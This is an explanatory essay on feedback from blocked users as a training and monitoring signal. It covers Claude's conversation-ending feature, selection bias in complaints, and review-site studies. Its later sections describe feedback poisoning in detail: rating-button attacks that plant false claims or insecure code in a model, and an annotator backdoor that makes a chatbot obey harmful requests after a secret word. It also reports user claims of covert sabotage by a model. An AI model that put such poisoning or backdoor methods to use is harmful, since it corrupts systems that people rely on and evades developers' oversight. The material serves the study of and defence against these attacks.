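# Feedback from adversarial or aggrieved users as a training and monitoring signal

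## Safety behaviours and the people they stop

A public AI chatbot may refuse a request or end a conversation, and the company that runs it may ban an account. The user can usually respond by clicking a rating button, writing to the company or appealing. Developers use these responses to train later models and to check how well their safeguards work, but most of the responses come from people the safeguards stopped. Some of them broke no rules, while others did and want the safeguards removed.

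### Claude's ability to end a conversation

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave two versions of its chatbot, Claude, the ability to close a conversation permanently. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) reserves the feature for extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour in Anthropic's consumer chat apps. Anthropic added it mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a consistent aversion to harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress with users who sought harmful content. In simulations, it tended to leave such conversations when it could. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, and presented the feature as a precaution with little downside in case it does.

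Anthropic directs Claude to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user explicitly asks for it. Claude is told not to end a conversation when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. After Claude ends a conversation, the user cannot send another message in it, but they can continue their other conversations, start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message in the ended conversation and continue from there on a new branch.

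When Claude ends a conversation, a bar appears below it with two buttons, one to start a new chat and one labelled "Give feedback". Anthropic encourages users who encounter a surprising use of the feature to press that button or rate Claude's message with a thumbs up or down. So unless the user asked Claude to end the conversation, the person who sees the feedback button is someone Claude has just judged to be persistently abusive.

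During the feature's first year, Anthropic's rules for users had no matching provision. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October and effective from 12 November, added one. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", in the same list as bullying people and glorifying animal cruelty. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company intends the rule for extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose", not for ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes or model testing. A broader rule would have affected many people. Caswell (2026), in *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*, cites research in which one in three Americans swear at AI chatbots.

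Ending the conversation remains Anthropic's primary response to such abuse, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) says this applies in the Claude.ai chat service and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, pointed out that the new wording does not mention bans. However, the policy's general enforcement clause, which makes no exception for this rule, allows Anthropic to warn anyone it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access.

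It is harder to establish what Claude does just before it ends a chat. Anthropic publishes the core of its system prompts, the standing instructions Claude receives before every conversation. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared two of them and found that the prompt for Claude Fable 5 included an instruction to give a single warning before ending a conversation, while the prompt for its successor, Fable 5.1, no longer mentioned ending conversations. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about this, it answered that the rules were now in a separate, unpublished block of instructions and required several attempts at redirection, then a clear warning. A model's description of its instructions is weaker evidence than the instructions themselves, though this one fits what Anthropic announced in 2025. A user who wants to argue that Claude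 broke its own rules by ending a chat therefore cannot look up all of those rules.

### Blocks, errors and two kinds of complainant

A *safety behaviour* is any action a system takes to prevent harm or abuse and that a user may dislike. A *block* is a single use of a safety behaviour on a user, which can be a refusal, a switch to a weaker model, an ended conversation or a ban.

A *false positive*, or wrongful block, occurs when a system blocks something the policy allows. Developers accept that these happen. Anthropic lists "safeguard false positives" as a topic in its developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, and states in its *Usage Policy* that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation". A *miss*, or false negative, is a failure to block something the policy forbids. Misses are hard to recognise from outside. According to The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations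 with abusive users*, a reporter tried to trigger the conversation-ending feature when it was new, but Claude kept chatting. That may have been a miss, or the reporter may not have been abusive enough, for long enough, to meet Anthropic's conditions.

Both errors depend on which set of rules is applied, and one company can have several. Anthropic's Usage Policy permits security research on systems that the researcher owns or has authority to test. But the system prompt for the chat apps, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), tells Claude not to write malicious code even for an ostensibly good reason. A researcher who asks for a working exploit to test on their own server will be refused, which is wrongful under the Usage Policy but correct under the system prompt. Anyone reporting a figure for wrongful blocks therefore needs to state which rules they used.

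An *adversarial user* gives feedback to push the system towards behaviour its policy forbids. Someone who tries to get instructions for a weapon and marks every refusal as a bad answer, hoping the next model will comply, is adversarial. An *aggrieved user* is a blocked user who objects sincerely, whether or not the block was right. A novelist whose violent scene Claude mistook for abuse is aggrieved, and so is a person who did insult Claude for an hour but sincerely believes that software should never end a conversation.

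Sincerity is thus a poor guide to whether the block was a mistake. The categories can also overlap, since a user may be sincerely offended by a rule and also rate responses strategically to get rid of it. An adversarial user may never have been blocked, since praising a harmful answer that slipped through serves the same purpose as complaining about a refusal. The developer receives the same thumbs-down from the novelist and the would-be weapon maker.

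### How feedback reaches the developer

The thumbs-down button is the easiest way to give feedback, and Claude itself directs people to it. In the system prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that it can mention the button to anyone who seems unhappy with a refusal, and repeats the suggestion for people whose requests for malicious code Claude has declined. This makes it easier for wrongly refused users to be heard, but it also means that Claude selectively invites feedback from people it has just refused.

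Written reports take more effort and carry more information, because users can explain what they were trying to do. Anthropic accepts them by email and through a form in the product, but its Usage Policy presents both as ways to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs. That wording fits users who received a bad output better than users whose requests were refused. Banned users can appeal, asking the company to review its decision. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, when the company banned 1.45 million accounts.

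Public complaints sometimes work where no private channel could. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) describes one such case, involving Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, that certain safeguards would make the model less useful for AI development without telling the user. These safeguards would act through hidden changes to the prompt or to the model's internal workings, whereas those for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity were visible to the user. Researchers objected loudly, and Anthropic eventually reversed the decision. The researchers could object only because they had read about the safeguards. A user who merely received a worse answer would have seen no block to report through a feedback button.

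In November 2026, after the release of Fable 5.2, users claimed online that Claude was silently sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Breunig attributes the low trust behind such claims largely to the Fable 5 decision. The essay's title suggests that the users may have seen a model taking too much initiative, which can look like working against them. If so, they were complaining about blocks that never took place.

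The last channel for feedback is cancelling a subscription or moving to a competitor. The developer sees only the departure and must guess at the cause, which may be a wrongful block, a correct one or the price.

Developers use this feedback for training and monitoring. In *training*, they use it to change the model. For example, preference tuning uses ratings to make approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Developers can also train on the conversations themselves. Anthropic may use consumer chats to improve future models under specified conditions, which according to EconoTimes include the user's permission or a safety review. In *monitoring*, people count complaints and successful appeals, estimate how often a safeguard errs, and decide whether to change it. They can change rules as well as thresholds, and Anthropic names customer feedback as one of the reasons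 for its yearly revision of the Usage Policy. A misleading complaint can alter the model's behaviour through training without anyone deciding that it should, whereas in monitoring it has to mislead a person first.

### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot holds 10,000,000 conversations, of which 10,000 are abusive, meaning that its rules call for ending them. The chatbot ends 8,000 conversations, 400 of them wrongly. These figures are invented, and later sections use them again.

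| | Ended | Not ended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 7,600 | 2,400 | 10,000 |
| Permitted | 400 | 9,989,600 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 9,992,000 | 10,000,000 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of permitted uses that the system blocks. Here it is 400 ÷ 9,990,000, or about 0.004% (roughly one permitted conversation in 25,000). The *wrongful-block share*, which statisticians call the false discovery proportion, is the share of blocks that are wrongful. Here it is 400 ÷ 8,000, or 5%. The chatbot fails to end 10,000 − 7,600 = 2,400 abusive conversations, about a quarter of the total.

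Both percentages are based on the same 400 mistakes, but the wrongful-block share is about 1,250 times the false positive rate because it divides them by only the conversations that the chatbot ended, while the false positive rate divides them by every permitted conversation. The false positive rate measures an ordinary user's risk of losing a harmless chat, and the wrongful-block share helps a reviewer decide how many ended conversations to reopen. A company that gave the reviewer the 0.004% figure would make its blocks look almost infallible, while a critic who took the 5% for the risk to ordinary users would expect about 500,000 harmless conversations to end wrongly instead of 400.

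Either the false positive rate or the wrongful-block share can change without the other. The wrongful-block share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the number of permitted uses and divided by the number of blocks, so it also depends on how much abuse there is. Suppose abuse falls to 1,000 conversations while the chatbot stays as accurate as before. It now rightly ends 760 conversations and still wrongly ends about 400. The false positive rate has not changed, but the wrongful-block share has risen from 5% to more than a third. Because abuse is rare, a false positive rate that sounds low may also be far too high. At 0.1%, the chatbot in the original example would wrongly end 9,990 conversations, more than the 7,600 it ends rightly.

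A real developer does not have this table. It knows that it ended 8,000 conversations, and it has the feedback that follows, mostly from the users it stopped. Those rightly stopped outnumber those wrongly stopped by nineteen to one, and they too have a motive to object, since a weaker safeguard would let them carry on. How often each group complains is a separate matter, but the people who benefit from a safeguard can hardly speak up, because they never see it act. A would-be fraud victim does not learn that a chatbot refused to write the letter, and when Claude ends an abusive chat, Anthropic hopes to protect Claude itself. The 2,400 abusive users whom the chatbot missed have no reason to report the oversight. The feedback therefore describes the safeguard's harms, real and pretended, and almost none of its benefits, so a developer who followed it would weaken a good safeguard as readily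 as a bad one.

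## Who gives feedback and who stays silent

Complaints are the first evidence a developer gets about wrongful blocks, and reviewers can judge how many complaints are justified. Even if the reviewers never made a mistake, the share of complaints that are justified could be far from the share of blocks that are wrongful, because wrongly blocked users may complain more or less often than rightly blocked ones.

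### From blocks to complaints

Let *w* be the wrongful-block share, *a1* the chance that a wrongly blocked user complains, and *a0* the chance that a rightly blocked user complains. Out of *B* blocks, *wB* are wrongful and lead on average to *wB·a1* complaints. The other *(1 − w)B* are rightful and lead to *(1 − w)B·a0*. Dividing the first number of complaints by the total removes *B*:

share of complaints from wrongly blocked users = w·a1 / (w·a1 + (1 − w)·a0)

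In the invented example, the chatbot ended 8,000 conversations, 400 of them wrongly, so *w* is 5%. The result depends heavily on who complains.

| a1 | a0 | Complaints from wrongly blocked users | Complaints from rightly blocked users | Share from wrongly blocked users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 40 | 1,520 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| 40% | 2% | 160 | 152 | 51% |

In the first row, most honest users start a new chat without complaining, while people who want the safeguard gone are more persistent. In the last row, most rightly blocked users know why the chat ended and don't complain, while wrongly blocked users are indignant and more likely to do so. The chatbot behaves the same way in every row. A manager who mistook the share of complaints that are justified for the share of blocks that are wrong would conclude from the first row that about one block in forty is wrong,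 and from the last row that half are.

The relation is simpler in odds. The odds that a complaint comes from a wrongly blocked user are the odds that a block is wrongful, here 1 to 19, multiplied by *a1/a0*. The developer therefore needs to know only the ratio of the two groups' complaint rates. Without it, the developer can learn very little from complaints about how many blocks are wrongful. If 51% of complaints are justified, the wrongful share of blocks could be 5%, as in the table. It could also be 51%, if both groups complain equally often, or 91%, if wrongly blocked users are a tenth as likely to complain as rightly blocked ones.

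The ratio can also change quickly, because rightly blocked complainants include adversarial users as well as sincere ones, and adversarial users can organise. If a campaign raised *a0* in the last row from 2% to 20%, complaints would rise from 312 to 1,680 and the justified share would fall from 51% to under 10%, even though the chatbot's accuracy had not changed.

Collecting more complaints does not solve the problem, because a small sample did not cause it. If the chatbot grew tenfold and ended 80,000 conversations, the first row would yield 15,600 complaints instead of 1,560, and 2.6% of them would still be justified. Only the random error would shrink, which would make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate. The 95% confidence interval would narrow from between 1.8% and 3.3% to between 2.3% and 2.8%, and neither interval contains the true 5%.

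A more prominent complaint button would change *a1* and *a0* themselves, but if it doubled both, their ratio would stay the same, and so would the justified share. The two shares are guaranteed to match only if every blocked user responds.

Silence does not mean agreement either. In the first row, 6,440 blocked users do not complain, and 360 of them (5.6%) were blocked from a permitted conversation. A silent user in that row is about twice as likely as a complainant to have a valid grievance. In the last row, 3.1% of silent users have a valid grievance, compared with 51% of complainants.

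It is hard to tell from argument alone which row is more realistic. Wrongly blocked users have better grounds for complaint, but they can easily open a new chat instead of complaining when Claude ends one. Adversarial users gain more from a successful complaint, but may not want the company to look closely at their accounts. Research on online reviews is useful here because some studies found out what people who didn't leave reviews thought.

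### Ratings from people who did not volunteer them

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected Amazon ratings of almost 80,000 books, DVDs and videos. Between 72% and 78% of the ratings in each category were four or five stars. The ratings typically form a J, with a small peak at one star, few ratings in the middle and a tall peak at five. Among products with at least 20 reviews, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution for 90%. Even products that averaged three stars had few three-star ratings, so few reviewers held the average opinion.

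Such polarised ratings could reflect customers' real tastes, exaggeration, or selection in who chooses to post a review. To test for selection, Hu and colleagues gave one music CD to 66 students and asked them all to rate it on a website that resembled Amazon's, and 60 did. Their ratings had a single peak in the middle of the scale and averaged 3.12 stars, against 3.54 on Amazon for the same CD. Only about 10% of the students gave one or five stars, compared with over 60% of Amazon's reviewers.

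Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to two filters. People mostly buy what they expect to like, which removes many potential low ratings, and buyers with strong opinions are more likely to write reviews, which removes many moderate ones. The experiment covered a single product, and the students had not bought it, so the gap in averages combines the effects of both filters. Students who listen to a CD because a researcher asked them to may also feel less strongly than people who paid for it. Much more data supports the J shape itself. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2018), in *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*, examined over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. According to a summary from Columbia Business School, many were extreme, and most of the extreme ones were positive.

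If blocked users behave similarly, the mild cases will be missing from the complaints. If a chatbot refuses someone's recipe request, they will probably reword it and forget the matter, while someone who loses a long working session will write in. The complaints would then leave out most wrongful blocks and make a typical one look more harmful than it is.

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) directly estimated how the chance that a listener rates a song depends on the rating they would give it. The study used LaunchCast, a Yahoo! internet radio service whose listeners could rate songs as they played. In 2006 the researchers asked participants to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, then compared these ratings with the ones the same people had given by choice. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among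 the random songs.

For 400 of these users, Marlin and colleagues used the random ratings to estimate how common each star level would be if people rated everything. They then used the voluntary ratings to estimate the share of all listener-song pairs that had been rated at that level. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a listener had rated a song, given the stars they would give it. That chance was 1.4% for one-star songs, 1.1% for two stars, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. A listener was about 16 times as likely to have rated a song they loved as one they hated. These five chances play the same role as *a1* and *a0* in the complaint formula.

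However, these chances do not measure only willingness to speak. In a survey, 78% of LaunchCast users said they rated songs they hated "very often", compared with 37% for songs they felt neutral about and 94% for songs they loved. That resembles the J shape, but it does not fit a 1.4% chance for one-star songs. The likely reason is that LaunchCast used people's ratings to choose what to play, so they seldom heard songs they would hate. Complaints about a chatbot are also filtered twice, because the safeguard stops only some users and those users then decide whether to object.

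Statisticians call ratings *missing at random* if, given the observed data, the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on what it would have been. Standard methods for learning from incomplete data rely on this condition. About 65% of the LaunchCast users said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it, which violates the condition. Complaints about blocks also violate it if *a1* and *a0* differ, because whether a block was wrong then affects whether the user complains, and this is unknown for users who stay silent.

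### Honest but unrepresentative

Feedback can mislead even when everyone who gives it is honest. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, modelled buyers who always review truthfully and showed that a new book's average rating can still start too high, because its first buyers tend to be fans of its author. The average then falls as other readers add their reviews.

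Li and Hitt tested this on 2,203 books sold by Amazon, with about 135,000 reviews. The average rating fell over time for 70.81% of the books and rose for 18.20%. Across the whole sample, the average rating started about 0.42 stars above a long-run level of 3.89. The fitted curve implies that half of that excess disappeared in roughly four and a half weeks. They repeated the analysis without each book's first five reviews, in case authors and their friends had written them, and got nearly the same result. Ratings were also more likely to fall for authors who had already published many books, who presumably had more fans.

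For 427 of the books with falling ratings, the average rating fell below its long-run level and later recovered. Li and Hitt attribute this to disappointment among people who bought the books because of the early praise. The pattern fits their model well, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred readers' tastes from the timing of reviews and the number of earlier books.

The first people to encounter a new safeguard may also be unusual. When Claude gained the ability to end conversations, a reporter tried to trigger it on purpose. If many of the first people whose conversations are ended are testing the limits, early complaints will be a poor guide to later ones, and a falling complaint rate might mean only that fewer people are testing the safeguard.

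### Fear of the answer

Amazon's customers risk little by criticising a book, but dissatisfied buyers on eBay seem to hold back. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) cites Nosko and Tadelis's finding that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one.

If unhappy users tend to say nothing, silence can be a sign of dissatisfaction. Suppose two eBay sellers each have 60 positive ratings and no negative ones, but the first has made 70 sales and the second 200. Both have a perfect score, but the second has 140 silent buyers and the first only 10, which suggests that a larger share of the second seller's buyers were unhappy. Dividing positive ratings by sales gives 86% for the first seller and 30% for the second. eBay can calculate this because it knows how many sales took place, and a chatbot developer likewise knows how many requests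 it blocked. But the developer must first know whether silence after a block suggests an adversarial user or an aggrieved one, and it could be either.

One reason for silence is fear of retaliation. Airbnb, an accommodation site where guests and hosts review each other, once showed each review as soon as it was submitted. Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, describe an experiment that hid both reviews until each side had written one or the review period had ended. Guests included negative text 12% more often and hosts 17% more often, but guests gave one-star ratings 31% less often, which Holtz and Fradkin attribute to less retaliation. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, report that hiding the reviews also led more people to write them, partly out of curiosity about what the other side had written.

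A blocked user complains to the company that blocked them, which may also be able to close their account. People with something to hide have a reason not to invite a reviewer to read the conversation, which would lower *a0*. But people discussing their health or their marriage may feel the same, which would lower *a1*. The Airbnb experiment shows that such fears can affect feedback, but not which group of chatbot users they would affect more.

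### Paying people to speak

If silence skews the feedback a company receives, the company could pay silent users to respond. Airbnb tried this from 2014 to 2016 in an experiment analysed in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022). The experiment covered 654,868 listings that had at least one booking but no reviews. Airbnb sent a reminder to guests who had not written a review after eight or nine days. For a randomly chosen half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

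The coupon raised the review rate from 24.19% to 37.05% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. If the coupon did not change what the voluntary reviewers wrote, the extra reviews averaged about 4.3 stars. About 11% of them were three-star reviews, compared with 6% of the reviews written without the offer, while one-star reviews made up less than 2% of both groups. The guests persuaded by the coupon were mostly lukewarm rather than angry, which fits the missing middle that Hu and colleagues describe.

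Even with the coupon, 63% of guests left no review, and paying for reviews introduced its own selection bias among those who did. The reviewed stays in the coupon group were shorter and cheaper, probably because $25 matters more to guests on a budget. Fradkin and Holtz also found that paid reviews tended to follow worse stays than unpaid reviews with the same star rating. The coupon therefore lowered the average rating, which made it look more honest, but the individual paid reviews were more inflated.

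The extra reviews did not lead to more nights sold or fewer complaints from later guests, partly because Airbnb at the time rounded average ratings to the nearest half star and hid them until a listing had three ratings. The response to the coupon is more relevant to blocks. A developer that offered free credit to any blocked user who filled in a form would hear from more people, but mostly from those who wanted the credit, and adversarial users would have another reason to reply.

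### Weighting the complaints

A developer can try to correct the feedback it has instead of seeking more. *Inverse propensity weighting* gives more weight to observations that were less likely to appear. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applies the method to recommender systems, which use ratings to suggest films, songs or products. A separate model estimates the chance that a rating appears, so developers can add the correction to many existing systems.

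For the first row of the complaint table, the method gives exactly the true share of wrongful blocks. Wrongly blocked users complain 10% of the time, so the method counts each of their 40 complaints ten times, for a total of 400 blocks. Rightly blocked users complain 20% of the time, so it counts each of their 1,520 complaints five times, for a total of 7,600. The corrected share is 400 ÷ 8,000, or 5%.

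But this calculation used the true values of *a1* and *a0*. A developer who wrongly assumed that both groups complain 10% of the time would count every complaint ten times and get 2.6% again. Weighting also cannot account for people who never complain, such as users who do not know that a safeguard has acted on them. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, recommends inverse propensity weighting as promising but warns that serious weaknesses remain.

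In the LaunchCast study, predictions were much more accurate with good estimates of these chances. Marlin and colleagues trained one model that ignored the reasons for missing ratings and another that used the five chances they had estimated from 400 users. On randomly chosen songs, the first model's predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average and the second's by 0.71. A third model learned the chances itself, with the estimates only as a starting point. It did better than the first model but much worse than the second, apparently because it ended up treating almost every missing rating as a two.

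The 400 users were few compared with the 10,000 others whose ratings the researchers used to train the models, and each had rated only ten songs. Their ratings were so useful because the songs were chosen at random. The equivalent for blocks is to review a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone complained.

### Praise and complaints in chatbot logs

Chatbot users, unlike most reviewers of books and holiday flats, sometimes try to get something the provider forbids. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found signs of this in users' feedback. They looked at what people typed after a response, such as thanks, a correction or the same question reworded, rather than at rating buttons. The conversations came from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M users were trying out and comparing models, while WildChat users got free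 access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats.

Liu and colleagues took from each collection 1,000 prompts whose answers had drawn praise, 1,000 whose answers had drawn negative feedback and 1,000 at random, and scored them for toxicity with an automatic tool. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read examples and saw that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the praised exchanges were attempts at *jailbreaking*, or tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules, and users encouraged the model to get it to continue. Some of that praise is adversarial feedback in the strict sense, and a developer who trained on user approval would reward the model for failing to refuse improper requests.

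In the same paper, Liu and colleagues found that refusals were not noticeably more common among responses that drew negative feedback than among random ones. This suggests that users criticised refusals at about the same rate as other responses. Refusals made up around 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. They conclude that users mostly object to poor answers.

This is evidence against the idea that blocked users dominate negative feedback in general, but it is weaker evidence about the complaints that follow a block. In a group of 1,000 responses, 2.5% is only 25 refusals, and a difference of ten between two such groups could easily be due to chance. The method also misses anyone who left after a refusal, since they typed nothing more. The researchers did not record which refusals were justified, so their figures cannot provide *a1* or *a0*.

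The finding about praise has its own weakness because a language model sorted the messages. When Liu and colleagues checked it against conversations they had labelled by hand, only 26% of the messages it marked as praise were praise. If its mistakes were random, they would hide part of a true difference between the groups, so the link between praise and toxic prompts might be stronger than it looks. But if the model tended to mistake crude or excited messages for praise, those mistakes alone could have produced the link. The examples the researchers read make this less likely, though the researchers do not say how many fitted the pattern.

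The chats are also old. Just over half of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, and the WildChat conversations were with GPT models from the same year. Liu and colleagues mention that logs from newer models were hard to obtain. Refusal rates and jailbreaking habits may have changed since then. A refusal is also only one kind of block. After a switch to a weaker model, the user can still reply but may not know what to object to. When Claude ends a conversation, there is no next message, so a study designed like this one would count the user as silent, however angry they were.

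## How malicious feedback changes a trained model

*Feedback poisoning* is giving ratings, reports or labels in order to corrupt a system that learns from them. People did this long before chatbots had rating buttons. Spammers have used large numbers of accounts to mark their own messages as "not spam", hoping the mail filter would learn to let the rest through. Google has described several such campaigns against Gmail.

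An attacker can also corrupt a filter without using the button. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, which learns from examples of spam and legitimate mail, and made it useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, explained that the attacker sends spam containing huge lists of dictionary words. After training on these messages, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks more legitimate mail. Every label in this attack is correct, and the damage is false positives rather than missed spam.

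The best-known chatbot case is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and which was supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day, users had it posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. However, Tay is a weak example of poisoned training because some of its worst messages came from users telling it to repeat what they said, which a chatbot can do without learning anything.

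### From a rating to a change in the model

A language model gives every possible response to a prompt a probability, which depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Preference tuning changes these weights. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a version called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits rating buttons because it needs only a verdict of good or bad on a single response.

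The developer first makes a frozen copy of the model, called the *reference model*. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, KTO compares the response's probability under the model in training, *π(y|x)*, with its probability under the frozen copy, *πref(y|x)*:

r = log( π(y|x) / πref(y|x) )

While the two models agree, *r* is zero. It rises as the model in training becomes more likely to give the response. A second quantity, *z*, estimates how far the model has drifted from the copy overall. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, which depends on the rating:

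thumbs-up: loss = λup · (1 − σ(β(r − z)))

thumbs-down: loss = λdown · (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

Here *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how quickly that value changes. The two *λ*s set how much each kind of rating counts. The loss falls if a response rated thumbs-up becomes more likely by more than the general drift, or if one rated thumbs-down becomes less likely.

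Suppose both *λ*s are 1, *β* is 0.1 and training has just begun, so *r* and *z* are zero and the loss is 0.5 for either rating. If the model becomes twice as likely to give a response while *z* stays at zero, *r* rises to 0.69. The loss falls to 0.483 if the user pressed thumbs-up and rises to 0.517 if they pressed thumbs-down. A single rating changes little, but many that favour the same behaviour add up.

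Each rating pushes the model with a strength proportional to *σ*(1 − *σ*), which is greatest when *r* equals *z* and shrinks as they move apart. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO therefore almost ignores examples that conflict sharply with what the model has learned, which helps when those examples are mislabeled. This gives little protection against a new lie, because *r* is zero for every response at the start of training, and a false response becomes hard to learn only if other ratings push against it.

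The *λ*s matter when one kind of rating is scarce. For data with one good example to every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good example 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one, though they say a different balance may suit tasks such as preventing toxicity. A developer who followed the general advice on feedback with one thumbs-up to every ten thumbs-downs would give one dishonest thumbs-up at least as much weight as ten honest thumbs-downs.

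KTO is one of several methods that use feedback to change a model's weights. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) learns from pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) first uses people's preferences to train a *reward model*, which predicts how well people would like a response. It then trains the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

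### A user with only a prompt and a button

An ordinary user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the response, so a user who wants to plant a false statement must first get the model to produce it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows a way to do this. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up whenever it picks the false one.

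A simplified model with only two possible responses shows why an attacker has the most influence when the false response has an even chance of appearing. If the false response has probability *p*, the attacker can reward it in a share *p* of attempts. Each reward pushes the language model toward it with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, since a response that is already certain cannot become more likely. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks when *p* is one half. Real models prompted in this way came fairly close to one half. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false response 43% of the time, and two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

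Hillel and colleagues then trained the two small models, which have about 7 billion weights each, and reported their main results for Zephyr. Of the 2,000 rated responses in a typical training set, 200 were poisoned and 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. The researchers assembled the poisoned examples with a script instead of collecting them from live chats. After training the model with KTO, they asked it about the same subjects without the instruction to choose at random.

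| What the attacker tried to teach | Poisoned option chosen in multiple choice | Poisoned answers to open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal exists (basic attack) | 51% | No clear effect |
| An invented animal exists (prompt also includes the question) | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| False claims, with direct access to the training data | 97% | 93% |

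Before training, the model chose the false statement about the animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Training hardly changed its score on a short test of general knowledge, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

In another experiment, Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and honest feedback. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoning. The attack therefore added 39 percentage points, which is much less than 73 but still a large effect for 1% of the data.

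The multiple-choice results also overstate how much the attack would change the answers ordinary users get. Each question paired a true statement with a false one, so the test resembled the attack prompts used in training. A model that merely stopped favoring true statements would choose the false option half the time, which is close to the 51% and 53% results. That alone doesn't explain the higher figures for the animal and the news, but even on those topics the model returned to its original answers when the researchers asked open-ended questions.

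It did so with training sets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false claims appeared in 16% of open-ended answers. To match that, an attacker would need to supply half of all the feedback, far more than one user among millions would supply.

Insecure code was the exception. After the attack taught the model to switch off a check that protects a program's connection to a server, 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks did so. Hillel and colleagues suggest that a model learns to prefer something it already knows how to do more easily than it learns a new "fact" that contradicts its existing knowledge. The insecure setting is a common piece of code, while no earlier training data described the invented animal.

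The last row of the table shows how much the restriction on ordinary users matters. In that experiment, the researchers put false answers to plain questions directly into the training data, again as 10% of 2,000 examples, and the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. So 200 examples are enough to plant a false claim thoroughly with KTO. Ordinary users are limited because the model will not normally give the false answer to the plain question, so they have nothing to reward.

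The attack was weaker with DPO than with KTO. Hillel and colleagues report that the model chose the false option "in 11% relative to model prior to any fine tuning", which could mean 11% of answers or an increase of 11 percentage points, and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but the multiple-choice result is far below KTO's 51% on either reading. The experiment supports the claim that the weakness is not unique to KTO, but does not show that every method is equally exposed.

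### Attackers with more access

In other experiments, the attacker is an annotator, someone a developer pays to compare responses. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and then marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. The attacker's aim is to create a *backdoor*, so that the finished chatbot behaves safely until someone types the secret word, and then complies with any harmful request.

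The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller of the two reward models scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs that contained the secret word. Poisoning 0.5% of the training data, or 212 comparisons, cut this to 42.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. On requests without the word, its accuracy stayed about the same, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

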